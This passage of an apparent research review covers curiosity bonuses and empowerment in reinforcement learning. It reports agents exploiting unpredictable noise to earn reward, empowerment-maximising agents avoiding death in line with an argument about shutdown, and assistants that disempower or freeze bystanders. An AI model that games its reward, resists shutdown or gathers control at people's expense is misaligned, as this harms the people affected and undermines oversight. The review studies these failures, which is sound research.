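| 10 | a tenth of its size | 44 | 3 |

The television almost stopped exploration in the middle row, even though the subtraction there should cancel the noise exactly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the sparse observations in MiniGrid made the network tend not to predict high variance, so they had to set λ low and remove negative bonuses. In *Mario*, the setting that explored farthest without a television subtracted only a fifth of the noise in theory. Its maximum distance fell from 1,092 to 451 when they added the television. A designer who tuned the agent in an environment without noise could therefore pick the setting most vulnerable to it.

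Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory. This is a serious weakness in an exploration method, because a curious agent spends much of its time there.

### Separating luck from ignorance in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues measure how well an outcome makes sense after it has happened. They give the example of betting on a hidden die. Someone who knows the rules and loses a bet on six can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which explains the loss even though nobody could have predicted the roll. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't explain the loss, and would have a reason to place more bets.

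The method uses a generator network, which takes the situation, the action and the outcome as input and produces a code for whatever was unpredictable. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and this code. If the reconstruction is accurate, the agent understands everything about the outcome except the part due to chance, so it gets no reward.

The generator could copy the whole outcome into the code, which would make the reconstruction perfect every time, and the agent would never receive a bonus for anything new. To prevent this, Jarrett and colleagues add a term that measures how much the code depends on the situation and the action. Driving both this term and the reconstruction error towards zero forces the code to contain all of the randomness in the outcome but nothing that the agent could have predicted.

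In theory, this handles noise that is always present, noise in particular places and noise that the agent causes. Jarrett and colleagues tested the method on several types of noise in a grid world, then on difficult Atari games where the emulator sometimes repeated actions. They added it to an existing curiosity method, BYOL-Explore, and report better results in the noisy games, including the best exploration of *Montezuma's Revenge* under those conditions at the time. When the emulator did not repeat actions, the method preserved BYOL-Explore's performance on that game. But for a screen of pure static, the code would have to contain almost the whole picture, so the generator has much more to learn than in the die example.

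### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Schmidhuber's remedy in 1991 was to reward the agent for improvement in its model. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes a simple version that measures the model's error on a transition, trains the model on that transition once, and measures the error again. The agent's bonus is the reduction in error.

This version has a weakness because the second measurement uses the same observation the model has just trained on. Suppose the model stores one predicted value, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards what the agent saw. If the error was 10, it drops to 9, and the agent gets a bonus of 1. The next random reading produces another large error, which training again reduces by a tenth, so the agent gets another bonus. These bonuses are smaller than the prediction error but can continue indefinitely, even though the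 model gets no better at predicting new readings.

Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose, avoids this by testing the model on observations that it hasn't yet trained on. A second network, the error model, learns how large the prediction model's errors were before its latest update. The agent then earns

bonus = expected log error before the update − actual log error after it

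If the update halves the error in some situation, the bonus there is positive. For static, the error is on average about the same before and after the update, so the bonus is close to zero.

The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same image again, while a 1 led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the bonuses for both types of transition fell to zero after about 150 steps. With the method that subtracts estimated noise, this took about 400 steps, and the two types earned different bonuses until then.

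Hou and colleagues then tested pure exploration in a three-room maze with 2,176 states. In one version, a wall showed random pixels, and in another, the agent's view changed to a random photograph whenever it did nothing. Their agent visited an average of 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method tested. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from states seen earlier in the same episode did slightly better than theirs, with 1,276 states.

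They also compared the methods in three Atari games, each with and without noise that the agent could turn on. Their agent had the highest score in four of the six conditions. In *Space Invaders*, noise lowered its score by 3.9 per cent, while the score of the rival that did best without noise fell to zero.

Hou and colleagues also prove that their bonus is at least a constant times the Bayesian surprise, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of what the agent learns, but a lower bound doesn't establish this, since a large bonus could come with little learning. The proof assumes that noise has the same strength everywhere. This excludes a television in one corner of an otherwise predictable maze, so the evidence that the method works there comes from the experiments.

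Bhaskara and Wang start from a different goal, lowering the model's total error on everything the agent has visited. Rechecking every past transition after each update would take too long, but most of the calculation cancels out. If the error on one transition falls from 10 to 6, then to 3 and finally to 2, the improvements are 4, 3 and 1. They add up to 8, which is the first error minus the last. Each visit can therefore earn

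bonus = error now − error that will remain after training

The agent doesn't know the second number in advance, so another network, the critic, learns to estimate it. The critic trains on the model's error on each observation, measured just after the model has trained on that observation. This target is slightly too low for noise, but the critic averages over many visits. Setting the second number to zero gives the ordinary prediction-error bonus.

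Bhaskara reports a test on a 30-by-30 grid in which the left half was predictable and the right half was pure noise. Agents started on the boundary. Late in training, the new agent spent about 70 per cent of its steps in the predictable half, compared with about 95 per cent for an agent that knew the true noise level and none for one rewarded for prediction error. The method clearly helped, but the new agent still spent nearly a third of its steps in the noisy half, where there was nothing to learn.

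The critic also counts errors that the model can't remove because the network is too small or training is too weak. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an advantage, since the agent doesn't waste time on things it can't learn. But the agent also stops exploring a complicated pattern it can't learn, just as it stops exploring static.

In each of these papers, researchers tested their own repair against rival methods and reported that it did best overall. This is normal in machine learning, but it makes the rankings less reliable than the repeated finding that agents are vulnerable to noise they can switch on themselves. Hou and colleagues found that this noise particularly harmed the rival methods in their maze, which agrees with earlier results from Mavor-Parker and colleagues.

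### Why approximations watch what the exact agent ignores

An exact Bayesian agent can account for every future picture on a screen of random pixels, even ones it has never seen, with the single hypothesis that the pixels are random. Once that hypothesis is well supported, the agent gets no reward for seeing new pictures.

The networks in these experiments don't keep an explicit list of hypotheses. With random network distillation, the bonus depends on whether the picture resembles earlier ones. With disagreement, it depends on whether several networks make similar predictions, which they may not do for a picture unlike any in their training. In both cases, the agent may have to learn about the static one picture at a time, while the exact agent needs to learn only one general fact about the screen.

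*VIME* showed that an agent's beliefs can be approximated more directly. But according to Hou and colleagues, such methods need a probability distribution over possible models of the environment, and the usual ways of maintaining one take a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

The approximations also have to distinguish two causes of the same large error. In an earlier version of their paper, Mavor-Parker and colleagues split the expected squared error into three parts:

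total error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the randomness in the environment. Bias is the error that would remain on average if the model trained on many different sets of experience, for example because the network is too simple. Variance is the error that comes from training on only one limited set. A curious agent should seek variance, because more experience reduces it, but the agent observes only the total prediction error.

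### Empowerment and the remote control

None of the experiments described here put an empowerment-maximiser in front of the television, so the comparison relies on the definition of empowerment. The result depends on what the agent can do with the set. The table compares three televisions, each of which is the agent's whole world. Every channel shows one fixed picture, and the agent already knows how the set works. Empowerment is calculated one step ahead.

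| Television (figures in bits per step) | Prediction error | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static with 16 equally likely pictures, which ignores the agent | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Button that jumps to one of 16 other channels at random | 4 when the agent presses it | 0 | 1 |
| Remote control that selects any of 16 channels | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The static and the remote control are larger versions of the random screen and the four-button console from the earlier example. In a more complex world, static could even lower empowerment by covering part of the agent's view and hiding the results of its other actions.

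The random button resembles the television in the 2018 maze. The agent can choose whether the channel changes but not which channel comes next, so it has only two options, which amounts to 1 bit however many channels there are. A prediction-error agent would get more reward from a television with more channels, because each change would be harder to predict.

In the maze, the agent's four ordinary actions are worth 2 bits if each produces a different view. A random button within reach raises this to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and a 16-channel remote raises it to log₂ 19, or 4.25 bits. The agent might therefore stay near the television, even though the noise itself doesn't attract it. Over a longer planning period, the agent would weigh the television against other places that offer many options, such as a room with several exits.

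An agent that estimates empowerment from experience might also mistake noise for control. Suppose it tries each of four actions 250 times in front of static, and every picture is different. Each picture has then appeared after only one action, so if the agent simply counts, the picture seems to identify the action perfectly. The agent would estimate its empowerment at 2 bits, but the true value is zero. Checking the estimate against new pictures would expose the mistake, similar to how Learning Progress Monitoring tests its prediction model on new observations.

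### Wasted effort or a misdirected bonus

In the maze, the television mostly slowed the agents down. A designer can easily see this failure because the agent stops reaching its goal. The Atari game *Bank Heist* shows how noise can mislead the designer too. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to stop the police. Each time the car leaves a maze and returns, the banks move to random positions.

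A curious agent with no task reward got stuck driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor the new positions of the banks. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that its game score rose, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, while the share of the maze it covered fell sharply. When they added noise subtraction to the same agent, it explored more but scored poorly. The score was therefore a misleading measure of exploration in this game.

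In *Bank Heist*, the designers wanted the agent to learn but rewarded it for making wrong predictions, so it could keep earning the bonus without learning once it found something it could never predict. The bonus was working exactly as written, which makes this different from an agent overwriting a stored bonus. Better planning would make the problem worse, because the agent would find and exploit noise more quickly. With a reward that estimates information gain, the problem lies in the estimate, so a better estimate would reduce it.

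A bonus for novelty can also attract an agent to danger. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent trained with random network distillation often collected all the points it knew how to get, then kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them. They also kept counting the curiosity bonus after a game ended, because this improved exploration. Losing a life therefore had little effect on the agent's curiosity reward, except that the agent had to spend time playing through familiar rooms again. The same design would be dangerous in a machine that could damage itself or injure someone.

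People and other machines can also be unpredictable. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot distracted by another robot whose goal it doesn't understand. If the first robot could also provoke reactions it couldn't predict, a prediction-error bonus would reward it for doing so, much as it rewards an agent for pressing the button that changes the channel.

Repairing the bonus doesn't make the agent careful. An agent stuck in front of a screen leaves the rest of its surroundings alone, but after a successful repair it resumes exploring them. The experiments measured success by the number of states visited, the game score or the accuracy of the model, and none of the repaired bonuses penalizes the agent for what it disturbs while exploring.

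## Experiments: agents that seek control for themselves or for a person

Experiments on control come closer than the curiosity experiments to showing what an agent does to its surroundings and people. In some, an agent maximises its own empowerment in a world it can rebuild. In others, its reward depends on how much control someone else has, and researchers watch what happens to that person and anyone nearby.

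### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

The first agents built to maximise empowerment could only move around. In a maze with corridors one square wide, an agent in a dead end can reach three squares within two steps, counting the one it stands on. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At a crossing of four long corridors it can reach nine squares, which gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The agent therefore leaves dead ends and heads for well-connected places. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, mention earlier studies of networks in which this short-range calculation often agreed with measures of how central a position was to the whole network.

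An agent like this does not change the maze. Salge and colleagues tested the same reward in a world that the agent could change. They built a three-dimensional world of blocks, inspired by the game *Minecraft*, in which the agent can walk, pick up a neighbouring block, put it down somewhere else or destroy it. At each turn it has 12 possible actions. To score each action, the program starts from the situation the action would lead to, tries 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions, counts the different positions where the agent ends up, and takes the logarithm of that count. The agent then chooses the action with the highest score. There are about 15 million billion possible sequences, so the estimate tends to miss positions that only a few of them reach.

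Three agents with different bodies used this same method. Each started on top of five layers of earth, in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, and had 1,000 turns:

- The climbing agent, which could step up one block at a time, usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels.
- The flying agent dug down and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it.
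- The agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole.

The third agent's measured empowerment overstated its control. The program counted the places the agent could dig down to as options, although going there would have meant losing its other options. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only places the agent could return from.

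They also calculated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have had in the same position. The climbing agent's finished world offered less empowerment to the other two, and the flying agent's world suited neither of the others. For a while, the climbing agent's building also happened to suit a flying agent. A second climbing agent could have used the staircase immediately. The reward doesn't include other agents' needs, so whether a control-seeker's building helps them depends on how similar their needs are to its own.

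The next experiment added lava, which killed any agent beside it. A dead agent's attempts to move had no effect. Agents received no penalty for dying, but nearly all of them promptly took a block of earth, placed it over the lava stream as a bridge and crossed to the larger side without touching the lava. Maximising empowerment was enough to make them avoid death, as expected from the theoretical argument about shutdown. The agents looked only for the best next action, but their behaviour seemed planned because each step towards making the bridge raised their estimate of empowerment.

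In a third experiment, the lava started above the ground, uncontained, so it spread unless the agent stopped it. From the same starting position, one agent ended up on an island, another in underground tunnels and a third behind a dam and a trench. The runs differed only in the random sampling in the estimate, so even a designer who knew the reward and the world exactly couldn't have predicted which structure would appear.

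All these agents had a perfect model of their world. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with an incomplete model might mistake its own ignorance of a place for noise and avoid it, even though exploring would increase its empowerment later. A prediction-error agent makes the opposite mistake when it stays in front of static, because it treats noise as something it can learn.

### The longer, wider tunnel

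Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, presented empowerment as a safety measure. Their method estimates it from images, without a model of the environment supplied in advance. They tested it on a ball in a square box, 20 units across, with a thick wall through the middle. Two tunnels led through the wall to the goal side. One was narrow and close to the goal, and the other was wider but further away. The reward was

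reward = 1 at the goal + β × empowerment

In the narrow tunnel, the ball often bumped into the sides and could reach fewer positions within five steps, so its empowerment was lower. As the designers raised β, the trained agent increasingly preferred the wide tunnel, even though that route to the goal took longer.

Zhao and colleagues call a state safe when the agent can reach many different future states from it, because it can then act to prevent outcomes that are bad for the agent itself. Their test of this kind of safety was mild, since nothing in the narrow tunnel could damage the ball, and hitting a wall only pushed it back out. The result shows that a bonus for empowerment can make an agent take longer in order to keep room to manoeuvre. But a delivery robot with the same bonus might cut across a playground instead of using a narrow alley, because the bonus measures the robot's freedom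 of movement, not the risk to children.

### Game characters that reduce the player's options

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, put another character's empowerment into the agent's objective. They wanted computer-controlled opponents that could adapt to new levels and rules without a programmer scripting every reaction. Their character chooses the action with the highest expected score:

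score = 0.5 × own empowerment − 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.1 × influence over what the player perceives

The last term keeps the character close enough to the player to interfere later. All three quantities use a three-step lookahead, and the weights shown are the starting values.

Suppose one move would give the character 1 more bit of empowerment, and another would take 2 bits from the player by blocking a corridor. If we ignore the last term, the first move adds 0.5 to the score and the second adds 1, so the character blocks the corridor. If the player's empowerment had a weight of +0.5 instead, blocking the corridor would lower the score by 1.

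In many games, losing health doesn't immediately limit what a character can do, so an injury wouldn't change three-step empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions fail more often as health fell. When a player had one of two health points left, their actions succeeded only half as often as before, which gave the opponent an immediate reason to injure the player.

They tested the character in a dungeon game with walls, lava and arrow-shooting turrets, changing the levels and the characters' abilities between trials. It found ways to obstruct or harm the player without any change to its objective. Different weights produced opponents ranging from opportunists to what they call "super-villains". The study described the character's behaviours but did not measure how often each occurred.

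The designers had asked for this hostility, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent maximising only its own empowerment would become hostile to people. It does show that a designer can get a hostile agent by specifying very little, without listing any harmful acts. In earlier work, the same framework produced companions when the player's empowerment counted positively.

### Helping without knowing the goal

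Other researchers have used the positive sign for assistants. An assistant usually tries to infer a person's goal from their actions, which can fail when the person behaves erratically or when the true goal isn't among the candidates. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose skipping the inference and rewarding the assistant for the person's empowerment:

reward = ordinary reward + c × person's empowerment

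The ordinary reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the designer chooses the weight c. Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. Opening B and C therefore gives the person all the available options without the robot having to guess which one they want.

They also argue that this leaves more for the person to do. If heavy objects block a hallway, the assistant can clear a path instead of carrying the person to the other end.

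Their first test used a grid in which a simulated person headed straight for a goal but couldn't move the blocks in the way. The assistant could move them but couldn't see the goal. The assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible futures and counting the different results. The person started either in a corner, shut in by two blocks, or in the centre, shut in by four. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

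| Assistant | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, without the true goal | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Infers it with every square as a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
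| Maximises a rougher estimate of it | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |

Goal inference usually failed because the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and both stayed stuck until the trial ended. An empowerment-maximiser would have moved the block, because that gives the person another square to enter. It was slower than goal inference, but the step counts leave out trials that never finished, which makes goal inference look faster than it was. A real person would probably have pointed at the goal or walked around, so the failure rates partly reflect how the simulated person behaved.

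Du and colleagues then tested the idea with human players in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to steer a spacecraft to a landing site. The assistant could adjust the player's commands but didn't know where the site was. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the assistant simulated several futures and used the variance of the final states as a substitute. It learned to keep the craft stable, and players landed successfully significantly more often, though an assistant that knew the goal would still be better.

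The substitute works only if random disturbances are small and similar everywhere. In gusty wind, a craft that nobody could control would also end up in many different places, so the assistant might count the effect of turbulence as control.

### Larger tasks and computer code

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) developed a version for problems with too many possible futures to count. Their assistant learns a compact representation of how the person's actions affect future states, then acts to increase that influence. It must observe the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues consider a major limitation outside simulations.

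Myers and colleagues also name a safety risk in the objective itself. If a person's goal requires giving up options, the assistant would have a reason to get in the way. Someone who sells a car, for example, can make fewer journeys afterwards. They also warn that designers have to be careful about whose empowerment they choose, and that changing the sign of the objective would turn the assistant into one that takes control away. The same change separates the companions from the villains in the dungeon game.

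*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write code. Predictable text gives the writer little to decide, so the method trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the person would have a real choice. It finds the longest continuation whose combined probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant may write three pieces of code with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, because their combined probability is 0.68. If the next piece had a probability of 0.6, the combined probability would fall to 0.41, and the assistant would leave that piece to the person.

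This calculation is very different from channel capacity. Under certain assumptions, it gives an approximate upper limit on the empowerment of the assistant's text. It also treats the unpredictable parts as the important ones, although a routine line can contain a serious mistake. And it covers only the programmer, although other people may have to use the code.

### A bystander in the grid

The assistants described so far could affect only the person they were helping. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2026) adds a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. In the paper's example, a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to arrange their own meetings, even if the assistant intends them no harm.

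They measure the harm by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant:

loss = bystander's empowerment with the reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Each term is a total over an episode, with later steps weighted slightly less. A positive loss means the assistant has disempowered the bystander. The reference assistant in the experiments acts at random. "Empowerment" here means effective empowerment, which is how much information the bystander's actions carry in practice about later states.

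This comparison can detect losses of control that a list of reachable places would miss. Suppose a bystander can go left or right, but the trained assistant always moves them to the right afterwards. The list would still include both squares, but the bystander's choice no longer affects where they end up.

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about actions that increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's, such as closing a passage that the bystander needs when this helps the user. If the trained assistant takes more of these actions than the reference assistant, the bystander loses empowerment overall unless the other changes in the assistant's behavior make up for the loss. For example, suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions, after allowing for the discount. If each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits and all the other changes add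 at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits in total.

The theorem mostly adds up assumed losses and gains. It can't predict how often an assistant will choose harmful actions, so that has to be measured in the experiments.

### How often the bystander lost control

Each test took place on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander followed the shortest paths to their own goals, and whenever either reached a goal, a new one appeared elsewhere. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while another learned to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither received any reward or penalty for what happened to the bystander.

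Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

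The difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but it is far too large for that in the last two. Greater ability therefore made the choice of objective matter more, though it didn't always make the assistant more harmful.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it's less likely to obstruct the bystander. They attribute the 96 per cent figure to the bystander's movements interfering with the user's progress towards the inferred goal, which the assistant can prevent by freezing the bystander. The empowerment-maximiser calculates its reward assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it has less to gain from stopping them. These explanations are hypotheses, and the experiment didn't test them by varying the assumption of random movement.

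In runs from the layouts with the greatest losses, an assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow gap and occupied it. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant left the box where it was because the user's goals never appeared there and moving it brought no benefit.

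The last case counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box. If the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing, leaving the bystander in the corner would cause no loss. The choice of reference assistant therefore affects both the rates and whether failing to help counts as harm. In the freezing condition, a random assistant would also sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet.

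The bystander's real loss of empowerment could also be larger or smaller than the measured loss. By definition, the bystander's empowerment depends on how the trained assistant responds to what they do. But the published algorithm tries each possible first action and then simulates everyone, including the assistant, moving at random for the remaining steps. It therefore detects a blocked passage or a badly placed box, but not an assistant that would reliably undo the bystander's next move.

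The sample of layouts was also biased, because the generator started the user in a confined spot with boxes next to it to give the assistant something to do. The percentages show that harm to bystanders is common in these worlds and depends strongly on the assistant's objective, but they aren't estimates of how often real assistants would cause it.

### Counting the bystander too

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (about 96 per cent). This rate is far higher than in the randomly generated grids, so it depends heavily on the layouts.

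In those 106 layouts, an assistant that maximised the equally weighted sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. Yang and colleagues see no objective way to set the weights, and they note that with many bystanders, the assistant would have to know which actions each one could take.

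A plain sum also ignores how control is shared. The total is 4 bits whether two people have 2 bits each or one has all 4. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore design an objective that combines power fairly across a population and over time, using rules from the theory of collective choice. They also replace empowerment with a different measure of each person's power, because they think what matters is whether people could get what they might want.

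### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham start from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. Call this chance C(g), reduced a little for delay. The person's power is then

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the exponent ζ is greater than 1. The exponent makes reliability count. Suppose one assistant would let a person attain two goals with certainty, and another would give them an even chance of each of four. The expected number of attainable goals is two in both cases, but with ζ = 2 the first assistant gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and the second gives log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits.

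Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how much this measure can differ from empowerment. In their example, a person has three steps and four possible goals, and there is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. The assistant can make either the board or the paths to the goals work, but not both.

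With the board working, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each of three steps, so there are 8³, or 512, possible sequences of events. That is 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't reach any of the goals. With the paths working, there are 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits, and the person can reach whichever goal they choose. An empowerment-maximising assistant would activate the board. Adding switches or steps strengthens this preference.

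Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had already accepted this property for an agent's own empowerment. Their second 2005 paper, *Empowerment*, describes an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash its own eyes detect. Evolution towards higher empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. This may be acceptable in a theory of how bodies evolve, but an assistant should help with things people care about.

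A possible compromise is to reward the assistant when a person's goal has a visible effect on what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the size of this effect goal revelation, which is the number of bits an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. The switch board scores zero because the person's goal doesn't affect what happens with the board. The working paths score 2 bits, enough to identify one goal out of four.

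Goal revelation has a different fault, which is that it can stay the same when somebody swaps the person's controls. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and trying for either succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in the same failure. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal on average. If the two outcomes are swapped, so that trying for the first goal produces the second and vice versa, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the person can still produce both outcomes.

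The three measures are nevertheless related. For goals that exclude one another, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

a minimum set by goal-based power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

In the example with two goals, the ability to attain each one 90 per cent of the time guarantees at least 0.53 bits of revelation. A high score for attaining goals implies some revelation and some empowerment, but a high score for revelation or empowerment implies nothing about attaining goals.

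Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations to rank. The same situation ranked highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments. This agreement is substantial, although these environments contained no useless switches or swapped controls. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 situations only about 2 per cent of the time, not half the time, as the researchers' comparison with a coin flip suggests.

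The paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the derivations and drafted the text, and that other AI instances checked for errors. Readers can check the switch board and swapped controls examples by hand, and these are enough to show that neither empowerment nor goal revelation protects a person's ability to reach their goals.

Goal-based power also has weaknesses, because somebody has to write the list of goals and the assistant needs an accurate model of how the person would pursue each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant could exploit the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the three measures is safe to maximise.

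Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a more modest use for goal revelation: monitoring systems that people already use. An operator would record how often people attain their goal, and how many of the listed goals come true on average, whatever people pursue. If people attain their goal 90 per cent of the time and one goal in four would come true anyway, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. The operator must also check that people succeed more often than chance, because a system that always thwarted them would reveal their goals as well. They advise against using the result as a training reward, because the system could learn to distort the measurement.

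### People who follow fixed rules

The people in the grid experiments were simulated by short programs. Du and colleagues' simulated person walked straight towards a goal, and the user and bystander in the grids followed the shortest path. None of them could complain, switch the assistant off, form an alliance or learn to work around it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people might adapt to being obstructed repeatedly. Adapting could reduce the harm if people found another route, or increase it if they gave up.

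The planning periods were also short. Yang and colleagues measured influence three steps ahead, and only over where people ended up. An assistant that did all of someone's work might increase their options on every such measurement while they gradually lost the skill to manage without it. Testing for this would mean following people over months and including times when the assistant wasn't available.

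The assistant in the 5-by-5 grid had no money to collect or computers to take over, so that experiment can't show whether a more capable assistant would first gather power for itself to give people more options later. The block world also can't show how a self-empowering agent would treat a person who wanted the same blocks, because the agent was always alone there.

An assistant in these grid worlds can block a person's way to a goal, but it can't persuade them to want a different one, as a language-model assistant can. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how people use language-model assistants in practice, and reports the first large-scale evidence that these conversations can reduce people's control over their own situation. It warns that training an assistant to satisfy users in the short term may encourage behaviour that leaves them with less control later.

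## Observation: curiosity and control in people and language models

Short programs with one fixed goal stood in for most of the people in the assistance experiments. Real people often explore without any assigned goal, and psychologists have tried to tell from their choices whether they want knowledge or control. Nobody can directly observe the reward a person is maximising, so researchers calculate how attractive each option would be under each drive, then check which calculation better predicts what the person picks. Since 2025 they have also applied this method to language models.

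### A game of combining elements

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed three weeks of play in the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time. Fire and earth, for example, make lava, which then stays in the player's inventory permanently. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (about 1.3 per cent) produce anything. Players get no outside reward. The 29,493 players in the data tried an average of 158 combinations and ended with an average of 51 elements, and nine players found all 720.

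The researchers gave each element an uncertainty score that depends only on how often the player has used it:

uncertainty = √(log T / (t + 1))

T is the number of combinations the player has tried so far, and t is the number of times they have chosen this element. An element the player has never used scores twice as high as one used three times. A pair's score is the sum of its two elements' scores.

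Their empowerment score counts how many different elements something can lead to. "Human" can lead to 83 others and "alien" to only one. Players don't know these numbers in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks on word meanings and parts of the recipe list to approximate what a player might guess:

empowerment of a pair = chance that it works × Σ (chance of each result × number of elements that result leads to)

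Suppose a pair has a 50 per cent chance of working, and when it works, it makes "human" 60 per cent of the time and "alien" the other 40 per cent. Its empowerment is 0.5 × (0.6 × 83 + 0.4 × 1), or 25.1.

To compare the two scores, Brändle and colleagues matched each pair a player chose with a random pair the same player could have chosen, and fitted a statistical model to the differences. They also ran two smaller versions of the game with paid participants. *Tiny Alchemy* kept meaningful names and pictures, while *Tiny Pixels* used the same recipes with nonsense names such as "Flut" and scrambled pictures. The table gives the weight of each score in predicting choices.

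| Version | Players | Empowerment | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Little Alchemy 2* | 29,493 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| *Tiny Alchemy* | 97 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| *Tiny Pixels* | 98 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

Empowerment was therefore the better predictor when players could guess what an element might be good for. It also helped predict when people stopped playing. In the online game, players were more likely to continue after finding elements that led to many others, but less likely to after successful combinations in general.

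Some of the empowerment effect comes from a simpler preference for combinations that work, since a pair that produces nothing has no empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, empowerment still predicted choices, but with a weight of 0.08. The uncertainty result is also weaker than it looks, because their tests couldn't fully separate a preference for neglected elements from random choice. The habit of reusing a recently chosen element predicted choices better than either score, with a weight of 1.76, partly because the game leaves failed ingredients in the play area.

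### Options or discoveries

Even the effect that remains after these checks isn't clear evidence of a control-seeking drive. An element that leads to 83 others gives the player 83 new options, but also 83 possible discoveries. A knowledge-seeker that planned a few moves ahead would want "human" for the discoveries it leads to. The uncertainty score doesn't capture this, because it measures only how often the player has used an element, not how much the player could learn by having it. Brändle and colleagues say other strategies might explain the same data, including learning as much as possible about how the game works and setting personal goals, such as making a solar cell.

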